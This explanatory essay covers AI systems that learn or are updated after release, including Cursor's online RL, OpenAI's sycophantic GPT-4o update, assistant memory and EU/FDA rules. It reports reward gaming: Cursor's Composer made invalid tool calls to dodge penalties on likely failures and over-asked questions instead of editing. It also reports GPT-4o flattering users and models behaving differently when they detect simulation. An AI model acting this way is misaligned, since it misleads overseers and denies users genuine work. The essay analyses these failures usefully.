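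In 2014, He and colleagues at Facebook described an advertising model in which engineers could retrain the decision trees every day or every few days, while a final set of weights could update almost in real time. Training daily instead of weekly lowered the normalised log loss by about 1%. In 2022, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, described a system that sends some newly trained weights to the live service about once a minute. In a live test, an advertising model updated this way predicted better than a version trained in batches.

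The benefit comes largely from being up to date. A model that trains every day may be no more accurate in December than in January if it only keeps pace with new products and changing tastes. Its update rule also stays the same, so it doesn't get better at learning. And it observes results only for the items it shows. If it wrongly rates a video as dull, it may stop showing the video and never collect the clicks that would correct the mistake.

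### Learning from use and being replaced

A service can also improve without any running copy of its model learning. The maker trains a new model, tests it and replaces the old one. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the year after its launch in May 2024. The maker can use users' reactions to train an update, but the model people are talking to stays the same between updates.

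The coding tool Cursor shortened this cycle to hours for two of its models. Tab suggests a programmer's next edit, and Composer is an agent that carries out whole programming jobs. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain say in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that most other makers of language models train on fixed datasets or paid labelling and release a new model every few months. Cursor's models are still frozen between updates, so the difference is in how quickly they are updated and how directly use drives the changes.

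| System | What changes | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook's advertising model, 2014 design | Decision trees and a final set of weights | Trees every day or few days, final weights almost in real time |
| Cursor Tab | The model's weights | Every 1.5 to 2 hours |
| Cursor Composer | The model's weights | As often as every five hours |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | The weights, in a new release | Five major updates in about a year |
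| A chat assistant with memory | Stored notes, with frozen weights | During or after conversations |

Frequent updates don't guarantee that learning accumulates from one product generation to the next. Cursor built both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on the same open model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. When a maker starts again from an older base, it loses the weight changes that came from users unless it trains them in again.

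### Rewards from accepted suggestions

Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. A programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key, and Cursor turns these reactions into rewards. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

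The model therefore gets the most reward by making a suggestion when the chance of acceptance is above 25% and making none otherwise. Cursor doesn't need a separate model to predict that chance. Its actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the suggestion's size.

This kind of training works properly only on actions chosen by the current version of the model, so each new version has to go out to users before the next training step. This is why the cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

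The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If programmers had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, the new one would show 79, and they would accept about 38% of those, which is again about 30. The number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, so the model mainly learned when not to make a suggestion. That is useful to programmers, but it isn't evidence that the model writes better code.

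Acceptance is also a risky measure to optimise. In *When to Show a Suggestion*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024) studied records from 535 programmers using GitHub's Copilot and trained a model to predict acceptance. They then used it to rank partial solutions to 164 programming problems, ranging from the first token of the correct answer to the whole answer. When the prompt already contained some lines of the solution, the top-ranked candidate covered no more than the first fifth of the answer for over 60 problems, and was a single token for at least 40. A short fragment is more likely to be right, and so to be accepted, even though it saves the programmer little work. Copilot may also have shown many short suggestions, which could partly explain their high rankings. Cursor's allowance for size could counteract this bias towards short suggestions, depending on how much weight it gets.

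Whether programmers accept a suggestion also depends on what they are doing. In a smaller dataset from 21 people, Mozannar and colleagues predicted acceptance with 61.9% accuracy from the recorded data alone, and 83.6% when they also knew the programmer's state, such as thinking about the code or reading documentation. A rejection may therefore mean only that the suggestion came at a bad moment.

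### An agent that learned to avoid bad marks

Cursor later applied the same approach to Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a cycle in which Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, converts the users' reactions into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. Cursor releases the new version only if it shows no significant decline on a set of tests.

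Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users over the same period. With the newer version, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. This is stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison, because changes in users or their work affect both groups. But Cursor did not report the number of users or the margins of error. The newer version also responded 10.3% faster, which may have pleased some users by itself.

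Learning from live use has limits that simulated training doesn't. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, explains that users won't work with a bad model, so it has to be good before they can provide any feedback. Simulated training can also run the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the results, while a user's request normally produces one attempt. However, Cassano reports that models can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and behave differently in it, a problem that training on real sessions avoids.

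A deployed model that learns from use can still exploit its reward. Cursor's model Composer acts by calling tools, for example to read a file. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, and Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward. This fits how the training works, because penalising a failure makes a genuine attempt less likely in similar situations, while discarding an example doesn't make an invalid call less likely. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

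Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Asking is often appropriate, but the reward gave Composer no incentive to stop asking and start editing, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor's engineers noticed the decline and changed the reward.

Both cases show a deployed model getting better at its training objective while becoming less useful. The reward itself favoured what the model did, so neither case requires a learned objective that differs from the training objective. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to sustain with real users than in simulation, because people who want their work done will notice. That argument holds for a coding agent that stops coding, but it is less reassuring when users like the fault.

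### The sycophantic update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

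OpenAI trains such updates with a mix of reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, safe and in line with the company's guidelines. This update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and user ratings probably amplified the shift because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

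An example with invented numbers shows how a change in weighting can have this effect. Suppose the total reward is a weighted average of a main signal and users' ratings.

| Answer | Main signal | Users' ratings | Total with 20% weight on ratings | Total with 60% weight on ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.74 |

Neither signal has changed its opinion of either answer, but once the ratings count for more than half, training favours flattery.

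OpenAI's early assessment was that the ratings, the memory changes and the fresher data in the update had each looked beneficial alone but may have contributed to the sycophancy in combination. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither account reports an experiment that retrains the model without the ratings signal, so the ratings' share of the effect is unknown.

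The checks before release missed the model's sycophancy partly because they resembled the training signal. In its A/B tests, OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI did not test specifically for sycophancy before deployment. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers and released it.

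OpenAI had put user feedback into a separate training process and then replaced the model, so GPT-4o wasn't learning continually from its conversations. OpenAI also still had the old weights to go back to. A system that updates every few hours could shift towards seeking users' approval in smaller steps, and its operators might have no obvious bad release to withdraw.

### Assistants that remember their users

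Many chat assistants now adapt to individual users through persistent memory. ChatGPT can save short notes, such as a user's dietary restrictions, and since April 2025 it has also been able to draw on past conversations. Users can delete saved memories or turn the feature off. Anthropic added memory to Claude later that year. A user's notes can change the answers that user receives without changing the model weights, which all users share.

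Memory clearly helps when it saves the user from repeating a fact, but a description of the feature doesn't show whether an assistant gives better advice after a year of notes. OpenAI's account of the sycophancy episode provides slight evidence that memory can make responses worse. The company had seen cases in which a user's stored memory increased sycophancy, though it had no evidence that memory did so broadly. Restoring the model's old weights would not remove such an effect if the notes stayed in place.

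### Replaying records from factories and offices

Industrial companies have reason to want continual learning because machines wear, products change, and a model trained on last year's data may become less accurate. Predictive maintenance, for example, uses sensor readings to forecast when a machine will need attention.

Researchers can compare learning methods for this job fairly by replaying recorded data, because every method faces the same sequence of events. But in a replay, the forecasts don't affect what happens in the factory. In live use, engineers might service a machine after a warning and prevent the failure that would have shown whether the warning was right. The learner would then receive different data than it did in the replay.

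In *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues (2026) use data from the engineering company Bosch to study catastrophic forgetting when a company can't keep its old data. They note that data volume, governance rules or system constraints often make storing it impractical in manufacturing. Their method reconstructs approximate old examples from the network's own weights and mixes them with the new data.

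This is possible because of how gradient descent tends to end. When it trains a network to separate classes, it drifts towards the solution that leaves the widest margin between them. For a simple linear classifier, the weights of that solution are a weighted sum of the training examples closest to the boundary:

$$w=\sum_i\lambda_i\,y_i\,x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is an example, $y_i$ is its class (+1 or −1), and $\lambda_i$ is zero for examples far from the boundary. A program can therefore search for artificial examples that would add up to the model's weights. For deeper networks, a similar relation uses gradients in place of the examples. Janetzky and colleagues found large improvements on public datasets and on data from a high-volume precision-machining process at Bosch. If the weights can reveal old data this well, deleting the original files may not satisfy a rule meant to keep those data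 private.

*ESCROW* (2026) describes a system for repeatedly revising an enterprise software agent in response to production feedback. The experiment replayed feedback from four successive 15-day periods, with 210 cases from each, through two versions of the system. One version kept earlier resolved cases and checked new revisions against them, while the control version did not. Over the four rounds, the control's success score on those older cases fell from 0.857 to 0.7, while the other version's stayed near 0.84. The two versions did about equally well on new cases. Repeated fixes can evidently undo earlier fixes, and testing against a set of old cases largely prevents this.

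Sometimes a model should not learn from new data. If a sensor breaks, its readings can look like a change in the world, and a model retrained on them will fit the fault. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) tested a procedure that could retrain a model, alert a person, or return to the previous version. The procedure's score was the number of correct predictions minus a penalty for each of these actions. If the penalty for retraining equals 100 errors, for example, retraining has to prevent more than 100 errors to raise the score.

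They expected their procedure never to do meaningfully worse than simpler ones, but tests on 13 data streams, eight real and five partly artificial, showed that it sometimes did. When retraining carried a small penalty in the score, policies that simply retrained often did best. The procedure also tried out each new model on a small scale first, and when the penalty for retraining was no larger than the penalty for a single error, dropping this trial improved the score on 11 streams. At higher retraining penalties, the procedure beat three simpler policies at once on four streams, each within a limited range of penalties. Caution therefore helps in some conditions but forgoes useful updates in others. The scores count every error equally, which suits routine predictions better than settings where one bad update could injure someone.

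### Why live figures are hard to interpret

The gain measure used by Asawa and colleagues requires a copy of the system without the experience. Live services seldom keep one, because the operator would have to freeze a version, keep giving it to randomly chosen users for months, and accept that those users might get a worse product. ByteDance came close to this in advertising when it compared continuous with batch training. Cursor's A/B tests compare one version with another, which shows whether an update helped but not the combined effect of hundreds of updates.

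Without such a copy, a rising acceptance rate can have several causes. Programmers learn which requests a tool handles well and stop making the others. Dissatisfied people leave, so the remaining users are easier to please. People also start giving a better agent harder jobs, which can keep the success rate flat and hide real improvement.

Makers also choose what to disclose. In the podcast, Cassano declined to describe Composer's reward signal, which largely determines what the model gets better at. Cursor published two cases of reward exploitation that its engineers had found and fixed, and OpenAI explained its update after users had seen the problem. These accounts are valuable because they describe failures in real use, but they can't show how often similar failures go unnoticed.

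### Legal rules for systems that change after release

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, defines an AI system partly as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The Act's introductory text describes adaptiveness as a capacity for self-learning that lets the system change while in use. The word "may" makes adaptiveness optional, so a system with permanently frozen weights can still be an AI system under the Act. The definition doesn't specify whether notes saved by a frozen model count as adaptiveness.

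Article 15 sets a stricter rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn, such as some hiring systems. Their developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of *feedback loops*, the Act's term for biased outputs influencing later inputs. For example, a program might rank job applicants and then learn from which of them recruiters hired. If it ranks a group of applicants too low, recruiters rarely see them, few get hired, and the new data appear to confirm the ranking.

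High-risk systems must also pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before they go on the market and again after any substantial modification. Article 43 exempts changes to a learning system from reassessment if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk rules, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

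The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a similar approach to medical devices. In December 2022, Congress explicitly authorized it to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one. The FDA published final guidance on such plans for AI software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

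Under the guidance, a company's plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the company will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. A company whose software detects tumours in scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners, and commit to releasing the new version only if it still finds a specified share of tumours in a separate set of test images. A plan can cover both automatic and manual updates, whether they apply to every device or only to those at a single hospital. If the company later wants the software to diagnose a different disease, it can't rely on a plan that covers only new scanners.
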